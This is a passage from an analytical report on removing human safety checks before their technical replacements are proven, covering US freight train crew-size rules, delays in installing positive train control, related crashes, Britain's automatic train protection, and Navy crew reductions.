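A check can fail because people are unsuited to the task, such as watching for a rare signal for hours, or because an employer has set it up badly, as when the first nurse tells the second the answer. Often both are true. Few people could have watched Uber's software attentively for a whole shift, but Uber also took away the operator's colleague and didn't watch the recordings. A practical way to separate the two causes is to change the conditions and measure again. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after a break, so some of what looked like a human limit was due to shift length.

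If a firm measures a check it has neglected, it will underestimate what it gives up by removing the check early. Suppose an overworked valve inspector stops 30% of cracks, and a camera that will stop 90% is six years away. Dismissing the inspector now lets through no more cracks over those six years if doing so brings the camera within four. But if regular breaks and better lighting would raise the inspector's rate to 60%, the fair comparison is with that rate, and the camera has to arrive within two years.

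Some critics of human checks concede that they work rather well. Boeing said its inspections caught at most 87% of errors. If the true figure was close to that, even a flawless replacement that would otherwise be six years away would have to arrive within about nine months to justify dropping the inspections early.

A poor human record also doesn't show how well the replacement performs. An inspector who stops only 10% of cracks is still better than a camera that stops 5%, and nobody can rule out that the camera is that bad until it has been tested in the factory. The camera might also raise so many false alarms that the staff start to ignore it. Uber's engineers delayed the car's braking because they worried about false alarms, and they relied on the operator in the emergencies that the software handled worst. The board wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", meaning monitoring automation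 for failures, but without the operator, nobody could have braked for a pedestrian whom the software did not recognise.

An organisation with a weak check and an unproven replacement can also make the activity less dangerous. Uber had tested in Tempe at up to 45 mph, but after the crash it limited tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh.

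## Train crews: the duties technology took over and those it did not

A device can take over one part of a person's job and leave the rest undone. Uber's tablet took over the second operator's note-taking, but nothing replaced that operator's monitoring of the road. American railways have faced the same problem several times. A freight train had a crew of about five in the 1960s and about two by the end of the 1990s, and since at least 2015 the large railways have argued that one would be enough. Whether technology can replace crew members depends on what each of them did.

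### From five people to two

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2022), a proposal for minimum crew sizes, traces the cuts in train crews to four changes in technology. The locomotives that replaced steam engines did not need a fireman to feed them coal. Portable radios let crew members at opposite ends of a train talk to each other, so the conductor could move from the caboose, the crew's car at the rear, to the locomotive. Railways eventually dropped a brakeman as well. A device on the last car replaced the one or more people who had ridden in the caboose to monitor brake pipe pressure. Better train control, such as systems that stop a train automatically, guarded against some human errors.

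The fireman is the easiest case because the duty disappeared once there was no fire to feed, and no device had to perform it. Even so, Arizona still had a law requiring a fireman on passenger trains when the agency wrote its proposal. A rule that sets the number of crew members without stating their duties can end up protecting a job that is no longer needed.

The caboose is a harder case. Freight trains use air brakes, which apply when pressure drops in a pipe that runs from car to car. The pressure at the rear shows whether the pipe is open all the way back. The first end-of-train devices reported that pressure to the locomotive, but they could not apply the brakes from the rear, as a person in the caboose could. Of Miché and Périnet's three tasks, these devices took over only detection. Action was left to the engineer (the driver), whose brake command had to travel through the same pipe,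 which might be blocked. Later devices could also apply the brakes from the rear.

Until then, the device did only part of the job. This was early removal if the railways justified dropping the caboose by pointing to a future braking device. If they thought the pressure reading was the whole job, they lost a check without noticing, and there was no promise to hold them to.

### What positive train control leaves undone

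Most American freight trains now carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge. The conductor keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and track workers, and deals with breakdowns. Positive train control (PTC) is the technology that might replace the conductor. The railways finished installing it in December 2020, after years of delay. PTC has to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

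The Federal Railroad Administration listed eight of the conductor's duties that positive train control (PTC) does not perform. Several railways want to cover those duties with a conductor who drives from train to train in a truck. The right-hand column below is based on where that conductor would be.

| Duty that PTC does not perform | Could a conductor in a truck do it? |
|---|---|
| Checking that the engineer is alert, sober and not using a phone | No |
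| Filling gaps in the engineer's knowledge and helping to diagnose faults | By radio, or after driving to the train |
| Helping to secure a parked train with hand brakes | Yes, if there when the train stops |
| Warning road traffic at a level crossing, or splitting a stopped train to clear one | After driving to the crossing |
| Updating the list of cars when the train drops some or picks some up | Yes |
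| Watching the track ahead when the locomotive pushes from behind | Yes, if there when the move begins |
| Helping the engineer to obey "restricted speed" | No |
| Helping when PTC fails or the train leaves equipped track | Only after reaching the train |

Restricted speed means going slowly enough to stop within half the distance the engineer can see, and never above a limit that is typically 15 or 20 mph. PTC enforces the limit, but it does not detect cars left standing on the track. If the limit is 15 mph and the train is going 10, PTC will not stop it from hitting them.

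Another device, the alerter, covers part of the first duty. It sounds an alarm when the engineer has not touched the controls for a set time, and brakes the train if nobody responds. This protects the train if the engineer collapses. But below 20 mph the alarm sounds only after about two minutes, and an engineer who is drunk or reading messages may still be able to reset the alerter.

Only some of the duties on the agency's list are checks that can catch or stop a dangerous error. Updating the list of cars is mostly paperwork, though firefighters need the list after a spill to know what the cars contain. Splitting a train so that an ambulance can cross the line is a valuable public service, but it doesn't prevent a train accident. The railways could give these two duties to a person in a truck with little loss apart from the delay. The duties that need someone on board are watching the engineer,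 the track ahead, and PTC itself.

The importance of the last of these depends on how often PTC fails. The Federal Railroad Administration's final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), cites unplanned outages at BNSF and the passenger railway Amtrak in March 2023 and at Norfolk Southern that August. Several railways also switched their systems off temporarily that year for planned engineering work. If PTC fails during a journey, the train may in some circumstances continue, leaving a lone engineer without the system or a colleague.

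This evidence shows that PTC fails, but not how often. The agency did not total the hours lost or trains affected, so nobody can estimate how many errors a conductor would catch during outages. The agency also pointed out that PTC governed only about 42% of the network's route miles in September 2023. That is a strong objection to allowing one-person crews across the whole network, but a weak one to allowing them on lines equipped with PTC.

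The agency also worried that PTC makes the engineer's job harder. Its screens draw attention away from the track, and agency staff had seen engineers take trains past the point they were authorized to reach while responding to the system's prompts. The agency reported those observations in a rule of January 2010, almost 11 years before the railways finished installing PTC, so the engineers were using early equipment. Norfolk Southern replied that its designers had arranged the displays to reduce mental workload. Neither the observations nor the reply measures how engineers perform with the finished system.

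### The railways' case

The railways mainly argue that nobody has shown that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. When the agency first proposed a crew-size rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" either way. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railways, quoted this against the 2022 proposal. It also noted that many European freight trains run with one person, that American passenger trains typically have one person in the cab, and that the Indiana Rail Road, a regional freight line, has used one-person crews since 1997.

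They also argue that PTC has made many of the conductor's duties in the cab redundant. Norfolk Southern told the agency that PTC had replaced the conductor's role. Dispatchers' instructions now appear on the engineer's screen, and the system prompts the engineer to get permission before entering a work zone and will not let the train proceed until the engineer confirms having it. For the tasks that PTC does not complete, Norfolk Southern proposed using ground-based conductors and other technology. It would plan to put a second person on board, where appropriate, when a train left PTC territory or its PTC system failed.

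Union Pacific had a detailed plan of the same kind. The company described the conductor's job as mostly preparing the train for departure and occasionally fixing minor mechanical faults, which it said someone in a truck could do faster. These workers, called "expeditors", would each cover a stretch of line, start from home every day, and no longer have to climb down from the cab and walk long distances beside a train on rough ground. In the first of four phases, on a double-track line with a highway beside it, a conventional conductor would also stay on the train.

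PTC was only a promised safeguard for much of the dispute. *Evaluation of Single Crew Risks*, which the consultancy Oliver Wyman prepared for the association in January 2015, compared the two-person operations of the time with future operations under a "fully implemented" PTC system. A second Oliver Wyman report for the association, produced in February 2015, made an economic case for smaller crews on busy lines. PTC would not be complete for almost six years. If the railways had cut crews then on the basis of those reports, they would have removed a human safety check before its technical replacement was ready.

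The January 2015 comparison has another weakness, which remained after PTC arrived. It changes two things at once, adding PTC and removing the conductor. If the future trains are safer, PTC prevents more accidents than the conductor does, but a train with both might be safer still. To find out what the conductor adds, the consultants would have had to compare one-person and two-person crews on trains with PTC. They also wrote that they had not considered all causes of accidents.

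Later statements depend less on the promise of a future system. Oliver Wyman's updated study of European railways dates from April 2021, and its assessment of work in the cab from May 2021. Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific presented their plans at a hearing in December 2022. By then PTC had been in service across the required lines for about two years. The railways may well have been right that the conductor added little protection against the four kinds of accident PTC has to prevent.

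But their description of the rest of the job was too narrow. The Federal Railroad Administration pointed out that Union Pacific's rulebook made conductors and engineers jointly responsible for the safety of the train. Crew members had to call out signals to each other, and conductors had to remind engineers of restrictions ahead. In 2021 and 2022, Union Pacific reported about 252 cases in which it revoked a conductor's certification for breaking operating rules. A company does not usually hold people responsible in that way for a job of paperwork and repairs. The revocations also weaken the case for conductors, since each one records a failure by the person meant to be the safety check.

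A conductor in a truck may be slow to arrive, too. A railway worker with more than twenty years' experience told the agency about replacing a broken coupling part before the mechanic, who took about 90 minutes, arrived. The same worker knew of a line that no truck could reach. These are anecdotes, but a railway could easily check them by timing truck journeys to random points on its network.

Finally, the railways argue that if trains must carry people they do not need while trucks become more automated, freight will move to the roads, which the association's researchers consider more dangerous. One of them, Mark Burton, a retired professor, put the trucking industry's potential saving from partly automated convoys at about 29%. The agency replied that its rule would cost far less than the railways thought and that it did not expect freight to shift. The railways' argument for early removal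 is better than most because it concerns a harm that keeping the check might cause, but it still depends on truck technology that Burton himself described in his paper as "nascent".

### Too few one-person trains to compare

Both sides accept that data are scarce. The large railways run all their main-line trains with crews of at least two. The number of small and regional freight railways with one-person crews fell from about 14 in 2016 to seven in 2021, according to the Federal Railroad Administration.

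A rough calculation shows that too few trains have run with one-person crews to settle whether such crews are more dangerous. In 2022 American railways had 1.34 accidents caused by human error per million train-miles. Suppose one-person crews had 20% more. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need about 155 million train-miles of one-person running. A 250-mile railway that sent ten such trains a day along its whole length would take about 170 years to run that far. The railways are therefore correct that the record does not show one-person crews to be more dangerous, but it would probably look the same if those crews were more dangerous. The calculation also covers only ordinary accidents. Disasters are much rarer, so an equal increase in them would take even longer to detect.

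According to the agency's own figures, the rate of human-error accidents rose by 41% between 2013 and 2022. That may be a good reason for caution, but it cannot show that one person alone would do worse, because nearly all trains had two or more people on board throughout. If anything, it shows that a second person did not prevent the increase.

With so little data, people arguing over crew size have relied on two accidents in 2013. In July, at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, a lone crew member parked an oil train without securing it properly. It rolled downhill into the town, where 63 tank cars derailed and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed, though a second person might have set more hand brakes or noticed that there were too few. They did find the railway had not properly assessed the risks of its operation.

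In December, near Casselton in North Dakota, an oil train struck a grain train that had derailed on the next track two minutes earlier. The oil train's conductor saw the fire and warned the engineer, and both got out about a minute before flames engulfed the locomotive. The grain train's crew then worked with firefighters to pull about 70 loaded oil cars away from the blaze. The extra people limited the damage but did not prevent the collision. In 2019 the agency argued that a railway with a good emergency plan could have sent staff to move the cars. In 2022 it countered its earlier argument by pointing out that no rule required railways to have such a plan.

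The Indiana Rail Road is better evidence for the railways, but it supports something narrower than their proposal. Its managers studied one-person operations abroad and asked the agency what they had missed. They kept shifts to nine or ten hours instead of the legal twelve and gave most crew members regular schedules. Most one-person trains carried a single commodity such as coal or grain, so the engineer seldom had to climb down to move switches or uncouple cars. When the railway's business shifted towards local work that required more of this, it ran fewer one-person trains. No law required any of these measures, and although the large railways cited Indiana's success, the agency found no commitment from them to take the same steps.

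The association's consultants concluded that Europe's low accident rates were explained by investment in infrastructure and technology, not crew size. But European freight trains average about 40 cars, while some American ones are nearly three miles long. According to the association's 2015 research, the European Union also allowed one-person crews only with a device that stops the train if the driver collapses and with signalling that dispatchers control remotely. In Germany, a second person has to be on board if that device fails. The European record therefore suggests that one person can be enough when the other safeguards already work, which supports removing the second person after those safeguards have been proven.

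### Who has to prove it

Over ten years, the US government drew different conclusions from this lack of data. In March 2016 the agency proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions. It withdrew the proposal in May 2019, partly because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and partly because it thought a rule would hold back automation that would reduce human error. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums.

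The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the withdrawal in February 2021. The court reasoned that by overriding the states, the agency had in effect authorised one-person crews across the country, and that the lack of data did not support that either. The agency made a new proposal in July 2022. It conceded that it had relied too much on the absence of data about one-person crews, because there had been too few of them to produce any. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 comments supported the new proposal. This shows how strongly commenters felt about crew size rather than how large the risk is, though some described accidents they had seen a second crew member prevent.

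The final rule of April 2024 requires two-person crews by default. Small and regional railways may continue one-person operations that are at least two years old, and may start new ones that don't carry the more dangerous cargoes, if they notify the agency and meet some safety conditions. A large railway needs approval, for which it must submit a risk assessment. The public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days. The final rule replaced the proposed standard, that a one-person operation be "consistent with railroad safety", with a requirement that it be "as safe or safer" than a two-person one.

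The railways challenged the rule in court, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. Judge Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that an agency may act on research, testimony and informed prediction when it has no good statistics. Serious rail accidents are rare, so demanding statistical proof would mean waiting for enough of them to happen. The majority also accepted that uncertainty about PTC, including its outages, was a reasonable ground for caution, and noted that the railways had produced no evidence that crew size made no difference.

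Judge Branch dissented. She wrote that the agency had relied largely on the same six research reports it had found inadequate in 2019 and had not explained why they were now enough. Its evidence that trains were getting longer came from data that ended in 2017, and its evidence of uncertainty about new technology came from a 2009 report, one of the six. The agency had not named any accident that a second crew member would have prevented.

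Branch also objected to the agency's estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment. The estimate left out the wages of conductors whom railways would otherwise have dropped. The agency reasoned that railways could avoid that cost by getting approval, but its lawyer said at the hearing that the agency expected railways to operate with two people as a general rule. The majority answered that the law did not require the agency to count those wages, and that the railways were speculating when they claimed approval would be almost impossible to get.

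The dissent argues persuasively that the agency's new evidence was thin and that the agency should have counted wages, since a regulator should say how much it costs to keep a check. But these points do not strengthen the case for one-person crews. If the evidence cannot show which arrangement is safer, the decision depends on who has to produce proof, and the 2024 rule puts that burden on whoever wants to remove the check. A railway with a good replacement can apply to use it, so the rule does not make the present arrangement permanent.

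A large railway will still find the test hard to pass. The agency has said that PTC, ground-based staff and other measures together could support an application. But if a train already runs with PTC and a crew of two, PTC can't count as a replacement for the conductor, so the railway has to add something new. Accident statistics cannot settle the matter, so the decision will rest on a risk assessment that the railway writes and the agency judges. In response to complaints, the agency removed some of the numerical requirements that railways had called impossible to meet. This made approval easier to get, but also more dependent on the judgement of whoever runs the agency at the time.

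The ruling left the rule in force, and the large railways' main-line trains kept their conductors. The railways had wanted to remove this check, and some of them first argued for doing so when its replacement had been promised but not delivered.

### Walking the track

In December 2025, the same agency issued a waiver that lets railways halve their visual track inspections before there is full proof that this is safe, reasoning that only a trial can complete the proof. Train crews also require a trial, because running trains with two people cannot show what happens with one.

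There are reasons to treat inspections and train crews differently. A railway that has kept its inspectors can restore a second weekly inspection within days, and the waiver sets a defect rate at which it must do so. Accidents are too rare to provide a similar trigger for train crews, but a railway could instead count the errors that conductors catch. Union Pacific's first phase, with one conductor on the train and another on the road, would have been a good time to do this.

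Automated systems measure track geometry, but a track inspector also looks for other defects, such as those at switches. In the 2024 crew rule, the Federal Railroad Administration described current research on some of that remaining work. The projects included drones that would inspect longer sections of track at once and a system that would use artificial intelligence to detect and classify track features from a moving vehicle. Where only such systems could find a defect automatically, the replacement for the inspector was still under development.

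The waiver nevertheless reduces visual inspection for every kind of defect, including those that the automated systems do not measure. Nothing now in service makes up for the weaker check on those defects. If a railway justifies that part of the reduction by pointing to future drones and cameras, the reduction counts as early removal.

Railways could cheaply find out how much this matters by recording the defects that their remaining inspectors find and the automated system did not report. With half as many inspections, such defects can stay in the track for up to a week before anyone looks.

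## Train control and air traffic systems that arrived years late

In early 2015, consultants for the large American railways argued that positive train control (PTC) would let one person run a freight train. At the time, the law required the railways to finish installing PTC by the end of that year, but they didn't finish until the end of 2020. A railway that had removed its conductors at the legal deadline could have waited five years for the system meant to replace them.

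Positive train control (PTC) is a good test of the assumption that promised technology arrives on time, because Congress set a deadline, government auditors tracked the work, and accident investigators recorded the crashes that happened while the system was missing.

### How PTC stops a train

A large freight train can need several miles to stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 briefing for Congress. PTC therefore has to act long before the engineer can see the danger. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) explains the version that the largest freight railways chose:

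1. Before the train leaves, a central office computer sends the locomotive a map of the track, the speed limits, and the limits of the stretch the train may use.
2. As the train moves, the locomotive's computer finds its position by satellite and compares it with the map and the permission.
3. Radio units beside the track report how the signals and switches ahead are set.
4. The computer keeps recalculating the distance the train would need to stop.
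5. If the train is getting too close to a point where it must stop or slow down, the computer warns the crew. If the engineer does not respond in time, it applies the brakes.

On 12 September 2008, in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles, a commuter train whose engineer was texting passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Positive train control (PTC) would have warned the engineer and then stopped the train before it reached the signal.

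The system has more than 20 major components, and it protects a train only if both the locomotive and the track have working equipment. This is difficult to achieve because American railways constantly run trains on each other's tracks. One company's locomotive has to process messages from another company's office and trackside units, even if the two bought different systems. Amtrak's system in the north-east, for example, finds a train's position from devices in the track instead of satellites.

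### Seven years became twelve

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had been calling for something like PTC since a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Within five weeks of Chatsworth, Congress passed a law, signed on 16 October 2008, that required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers and on busy freight lines that carry cargo that is poisonous to inhale.

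By September 2015 most railways were clearly going to miss the deadline. GAO interviewed 29 of them. Twenty expected to finish between one and five years late, and three could not give a date. Five expected to finish their own tracks on time, and one had an exemption because its trains ran slowly. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. It also allowed up to two more years for railways that had installed all their equipment, obtained their radio frequencies, trained their staff and met certain other conditions.

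Most railways needed the extra time. In March 2018, Fleming told the Senate on GAO's behalf that 7 to 19 of the 29 commuter railways might neither meet the new deadline nor finish enough testing to qualify for more time (*Positive Train Control*, 2018). In October, Fleming (2018) reported in another statement of the same title that 21 of 29 passenger railways expected to need an extension, for themselves or for the owner of the track they used. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) counted the railways that had fully finished, including the links to other companies' trains.

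| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | PTC in operation on 66% of the required freight route miles and 24% of the passenger route miles |
| June 2018 | 8 of 28 commuter railways testing PTC on trains in regular service |
| End of 2018 | 4 of 42 railways finished |
| End of 2019 | Still 4 of 42 finished |
| 29 December 2020 | PTC in operation on all 57,536 required route miles |

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control (PTC) was complete two days before the final deadline. The work had taken a little over twelve years instead of a little over seven, about 70% longer than the law originally allowed. This delay was well short of the doubling that Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data imply for about a quarter of late IT projects. PTC also covered less track than first planned. In 2012 the agency let railways leave it off lines that would no longer carry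 poisonous cargoes by the deadline, which was expected to remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles.

Forecasts for individual railways were often wrong, even when the people making them knew the work well. In February 2013 a Federal Railroad Administration official named four railways as the only ones that might be on schedule for 2015. One was the Alaska Railroad. By 2015 it expected to finish in December 2018, and in February 2020 the agency listed it as at risk of missing even the final deadline. Caltrain, a commuter railway near San Francisco, told GAO in 2015 that it would finish equipping its own track and locomotives that December. Two and a half years later it had installed less than 90% of its equipment.

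The industry's collective forecast in 2015 was much more accurate than the statutory deadline. Most railways expected to be one to five years late, and all of them finished within five. By 2015 they had spent seven years on the project, whereas Congress had chosen its date before anyone had designed the system. A manager who plans to remove a human check on a certain date should therefore ask when that date was set and what the people who set it knew.

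### What held it up

Some parts of PTC existed before 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together. Many railways had the most trouble with the central office software. In 2013 the large railways expected a final version in 2014, but it was still in testing in September 2015. Of the 29 railways GAO interviewed, 22 named integration and field testing as an actual or possible cause of delay, more than named any other cause.

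Testing took so long partly because it kept revealing faults. One small freight railway found thousands of defects. Laboratory tests revealed two dangerous defects in locomotives' onboard software, and railways suspended their trials in regular service. Correcting one part could also mean changing and retesting others. To save time, some railways installed equipment before its software was final, and GAO warned that this could create further risks.

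Other causes had little to do with the technology:

- **Suppliers.** Only two companies made the central office servers and two made the onboard computers. One small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railway intervened.
- **Track access.** A commuter railway with a single track could install equipment only on Sundays and for four hours a night.
- **Radio masts.** Freight railways put up about 10,000 trackside radio poles without the environmental and historical reviews that federal law required. The communications regulator asked them to stop in 2013, and railways told GAO that they lost at least a year.
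- **The safety regulator.** The Federal Railroad Administration had 13 technical staff for PTC in 2015. It had to approve safety plans that could exceed 5,000 pages, and the first took about seven months.

Eleven of the 29 railways named money as a problem. One small railway expected to spend $32 million, as much as it normally invested in ten years. Commuter railways also had to choose between PTC and repairs to things like bridges. Three of the four that expected to be on time in 2015 had received state or federal money that helped.

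However, the four largest freight railways GAO interviewed did not name funding as a problem. This bears on the claim that savings from removing a check can speed up its replacement, because these railways were among the companies that later wanted to take conductors off their trains. If money was not delaying their part of the work, saving the conductors' wages would probably not have brought PTC sooner. More money might have attracted new suppliers, but it could not have helped find the software defects in advance or shortened the regulator's queue.

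### The crashes in between

Sumwalt (2018), then chairman of the NTSB, told Congress in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that positive train control could have prevented 22 accidents since the 2008 law. Those accidents killed 29 people and injured more than 500. Sumwalt described most of the worst ones in that testimony and another, at Red Oak, in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (2018).

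| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Red Oak, Iowa | A coal train ran into a standing maintenance train | 2 |
| June 2012 | Goodwell, Oklahoma | Two freight trains collided | 3 |
| December 2013 | The Bronx, New York | A commuter train took a 30 mph curve at far above the limit | 4 |
| May 2015 | Philadelphia | An Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph | 8 |
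| December 2017 | DuPont, Washington | An Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph | 3 |
| February 2018 | Cayce, South Carolina | A wrongly set switch sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train | 2 |

The missed deadline could explain at most 12 of the 29 deaths up to September 2018, including the five at DuPont and Cayce. The first four accidents in the table killed the other 17 people before the end of 2015, when the original law did not yet require PTC to be working. Those 17 deaths are better evidence of the danger of operating without PTC, or of how many lives an earlier law might have saved.

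The accidents are also evidence that a second crew member does not reliably catch errors. Large American freight railways generally had two people on each train during these years, and freight trains still collided because crews were tired or inattentive. At DuPont, a conductor who was learning the route sat beside the engineer. But investigators do not get a report when a conductor reminds an engineer about a signal and no accident follows, so accident records cannot show what share of errors a second crew member catches.

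### A new line without PTC

The DuPont derailment happened on 18 December 2017, on the first regular passenger trip over a rebuilt line. The regional transit agency that owned the track planned to use positive train control (PTC) to protect trains at a curve where the speed limit fell from 79 to 30 mph, but was still installing it. Amtrak also planned to add a human check by making the curve a "crew focus zone", where crew members have to warn each other about a coming speed limit, but not until January 2018.

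According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), neither positive train control (PTC) nor any other measure against the danger was in place. The engineer had qualified on the route two days earlier, after only three practice trips at the controls, and was driving a passenger train on it unsupervised for the first time.

This curve had never had a crew focus zone, so the case is one of a new activity started on a promise rather than the early removal of a safety check. Waiting for the zone would have delayed the opening by only a few weeks. The NTSB recommended that the regulator ban passenger trains from new or rebuilt lines until PTC works on them.

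### Signals switched off to install the replacement

At Cayce, the freight railway CSX had switched off the signals for work that included preparing the line for PTC, so a dispatcher was giving trains permission to proceed. A freight crew had parked their train on a side track and told the dispatcher that the main line was clear, but the switch was still set for the side track. The Amtrak train went onto the side track at 57 mph.

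A similar collision had happened at Granger, Wyoming, in March 2016, while signals there were also off for PTC installation and testing, but it caused only minor injuries. Sumwalt told Congress that safety in both places depended on people setting the switches without error, and that neither technology nor supervision guarded against a mistake.

In both cases the railways had switched off a technical safeguard, not a human check, so neither was early removal. But the effect was much the same. The railways had lost the old protection, partly because they were installing the new one, which was not ready. Estimates of the harm from a late safeguard should include the gaps in protection that installation creates.

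After Cayce, the NTSB urged the Federal Railroad Administration to close this gap with a simple order requiring the next train to approach such a switch slowly, so that its crew could check the setting and report it before other trains went through at full speed. The agency proposed voluntary advice instead, and the NTSB classed that response as unacceptable.

### The argument over more time

The railways' best argument in 2015 was that they could not finish implementing positive train control by the legal deadline in December. Of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed, 27 supported an extension, and several said their schedules would be the same with or without one. Some worried about fines and about liability after an accident. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Positive Train Control* (2025), the printed record of a 2018 hearing, many were considering halting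 passenger trains or shipments of essential supplies, including water-treatment chemicals. A shutdown would have moved some travellers and freight onto the roads, and towns would have had to find other ways to get those chemicals.

They also pointed to the cost. The head of the commuter railways' association told Congress that PTC would cost its members about $4 billion, which he called "staggering" for publicly funded services, as Insurance Journal reported in 2018. The regulator itself estimated in 2009 that PTC's safety benefits would be worth $90 million a year, while maintenance alone would cost $850 million a year. Nearly all deaths on American railways involve trespassers or vehicles at level crossings, and PTC was not designed to prevent those deaths.

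Those figures are a serious argument against requiring PTC on so many lines, but a weaker one for taking longer to install it. They are also based on past accidents, and one disaster can change the average. In 2005 a wrongly set switch sent a train carrying chlorine into a parked train. The gas killed nine people and forced 5,400 to leave their homes.

Critics replied that the railways had already had plenty of time. At a February 2018 hearing, a vice-president of a rail workers' union complained that the United States had reached the moon in less than nine years, according to the union's website (BLET 2018). In 2019, NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy demanded "no more extensions, no more excuses, and no more delays," METRO Magazine reported. The complaint is partly justified for railways that started late, and some railways told GAO that a blanket extension might encourage others to delay.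 But the moon comparison leaves out the problem of making dozens of companies' equipment work together while their trains kept running.

Rushing could also have been dangerous. After a train collision in China killed 40 passengers in 2011, it emerged that the train control system had not been tested enough. The two dangerous defects caught in American laboratory tests show why the railways needed time for trials.

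By late 2015, extending the deadline for positive train control (PTC) was probably the right choice. Running trains without other protection in the meantime was much harder to defend, because better options existed. After the Bronx derailment, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104* required Metro-North, the commuter railway involved, to adapt its existing signal system to control speed where the limit dropped sharply. Until it did, two qualified employees had to be in the cab at those places. Other commuter railways already had signals that would have slowed the train, so Metro-North did not need to wait for PTC.

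The order was nearly the opposite of early removal, because the regulator added a person to make up for the missing technology and required that person to stay until the technical work was finished. In 2015 Congress took a more limited step, requiring passenger railways to list every place where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph and plan protection there. The DuPont curve was not on any list, because the line had not yet been rebuilt and nobody had to update the lists afterwards.

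### The crews stayed

Positive train control (PTC) was delayed, and most freight trains kept two-person crews throughout the delay. When the system was complete, Ronald Batory, head of the Federal Railroad Administration, said that it was no substitute for the people who run and maintain the trains.

The accident record therefore covers trains that ran without PTC but with their usual crews, so it cannot show how many more accidents smaller crews would have had.

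### Britain's automatic train protection

Britain made a similar promise but never installed most of the technology. In December 1988 a crash near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Faulty wiring had left a signal showing the wrong indication, so a system that makes trains obey signals would not have prevented it. Even so, the public inquiry backed British Rail's plan for automatic train protection (ATP), which monitors a train's speed and brakes it before it can pass a red signal. The inquiry recommended fitting ATP within five years of choosing a system. British Rail tried it on two routes, but in the mid-1990s the government accepted that fitting it across the network would cost too much for the number of lives it would save.

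Two crashes then made the decision look worse. At Southall in 1997, an express passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Its ATP equipment was not switched on, and an older warning system was also out of use. At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, a commuter train without ATP passed a red signal and collided with an express, killing 31. Britain eventually fitted a simpler, cheaper system that stops many, but not all, trains that pass a red signal.

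The British case is firmer evidence about timing than about early removal. It shows that a safeguard can have the support of a public inquiry and still never reach most of the network. Each of these passenger trains had one driver in the cab, but that would count as early removal only if the railway had withdrawn a second driver and given the coming of ATP as a reason. Neither the crashes nor the decision to scale ATP back establishes that.

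### The Advanced Automation System

The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar failure in air traffic control. In the 1980s it planned to replace controllers' ageing computers and displays with the Advanced Automation System, and it expected later stages of automation to let each controller handle more aircraft. IBM won the main contract in 1988. By 1994 the project was years late and its estimated cost had risen from about $2.5 billion to about $7 billion. The agency cancelled parts of it and replaced others with simpler projects, so controllers kept using the old equipment for much longer than planned.

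The agency had lost most of its controllers in August 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them for an illegal strike. These dismissals were not a case of early removal, because the strike prompted them, even though a large automation project later failed. Showing early removal would require evidence that the agency later left posts empty because it expected the new system to make them unnecessary, not just a forecast that automation would save staff.

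## Staff cut before the replacement worked, and the cost of restoring them

A late replacement would do little harm if an organisation could restore the human check it had dropped in only a few weeks. The US Navy, the Canadian government and Boeing all cut, or planned to cut, people whose work technology was supposed to take over, and all three later changed course. The Navy's attempt to restore staff has the longest record.

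### Smaller crews on the same ships

In 2001 the Navy began a programme called "optimal manning" to shrink the crews of ships already in service. Many of the sailors it affected were cooks or clerks, but crews also include lookouts, who watch for other ships, and technicians, who find faults in radars and engines.

*Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy* (Rodney, Bowes and colleagues, 2009) describes the main trial. From June 2001 to October 2002, the crew of the destroyer USS Milius suggested ways to save work, and the Navy adopted many of them. Most were cheap changes to policy, procedure or equipment, and the ship performed satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy then stopped posting lookouts on the two sides of the ship in typical conditions at sea and merged several watch stations. It extended the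 changes to its other cruisers and destroyers in March 2004.

In February 2002 the Navy made another reduction, without any trial, by changing the figures in the computer model that converts a ship's workload into a number of sailors. It raised the assumed working week from 67 hours to 70, which by itself cuts the calculated crew by about 4% without removing any work. It also halved the allowance for getting ready for a job and putting things away afterwards. Officials told GAO that they wanted to bring the calculated requirement down to the number of posts the Navy was already paying for. They cited a study of working hours, but the study covered a single ship and warned against using its results to lengthen the week on others.

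The Navy expected technology to do some of the crew's work. *Reduced Manning in DDG 51 Class Warships* (Hinkle and Glover, 2004) set out the options for one class of destroyer in the same month that the wider cuts began. New consoles that would let one person do several jobs had tested well, but they were expensive and slow to introduce, so the study classed them as "not a near-term initiative". Damage-control teams could shrink from 89 people to as few as 45, partly through new technology. Experts on land would help with repairs if the ships had enough bandwidth.

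The study also assumed that support on shore would be ready by the time the crews shrank. It recorded the sceptics' reply that nobody could guarantee the savings would pay for that support.

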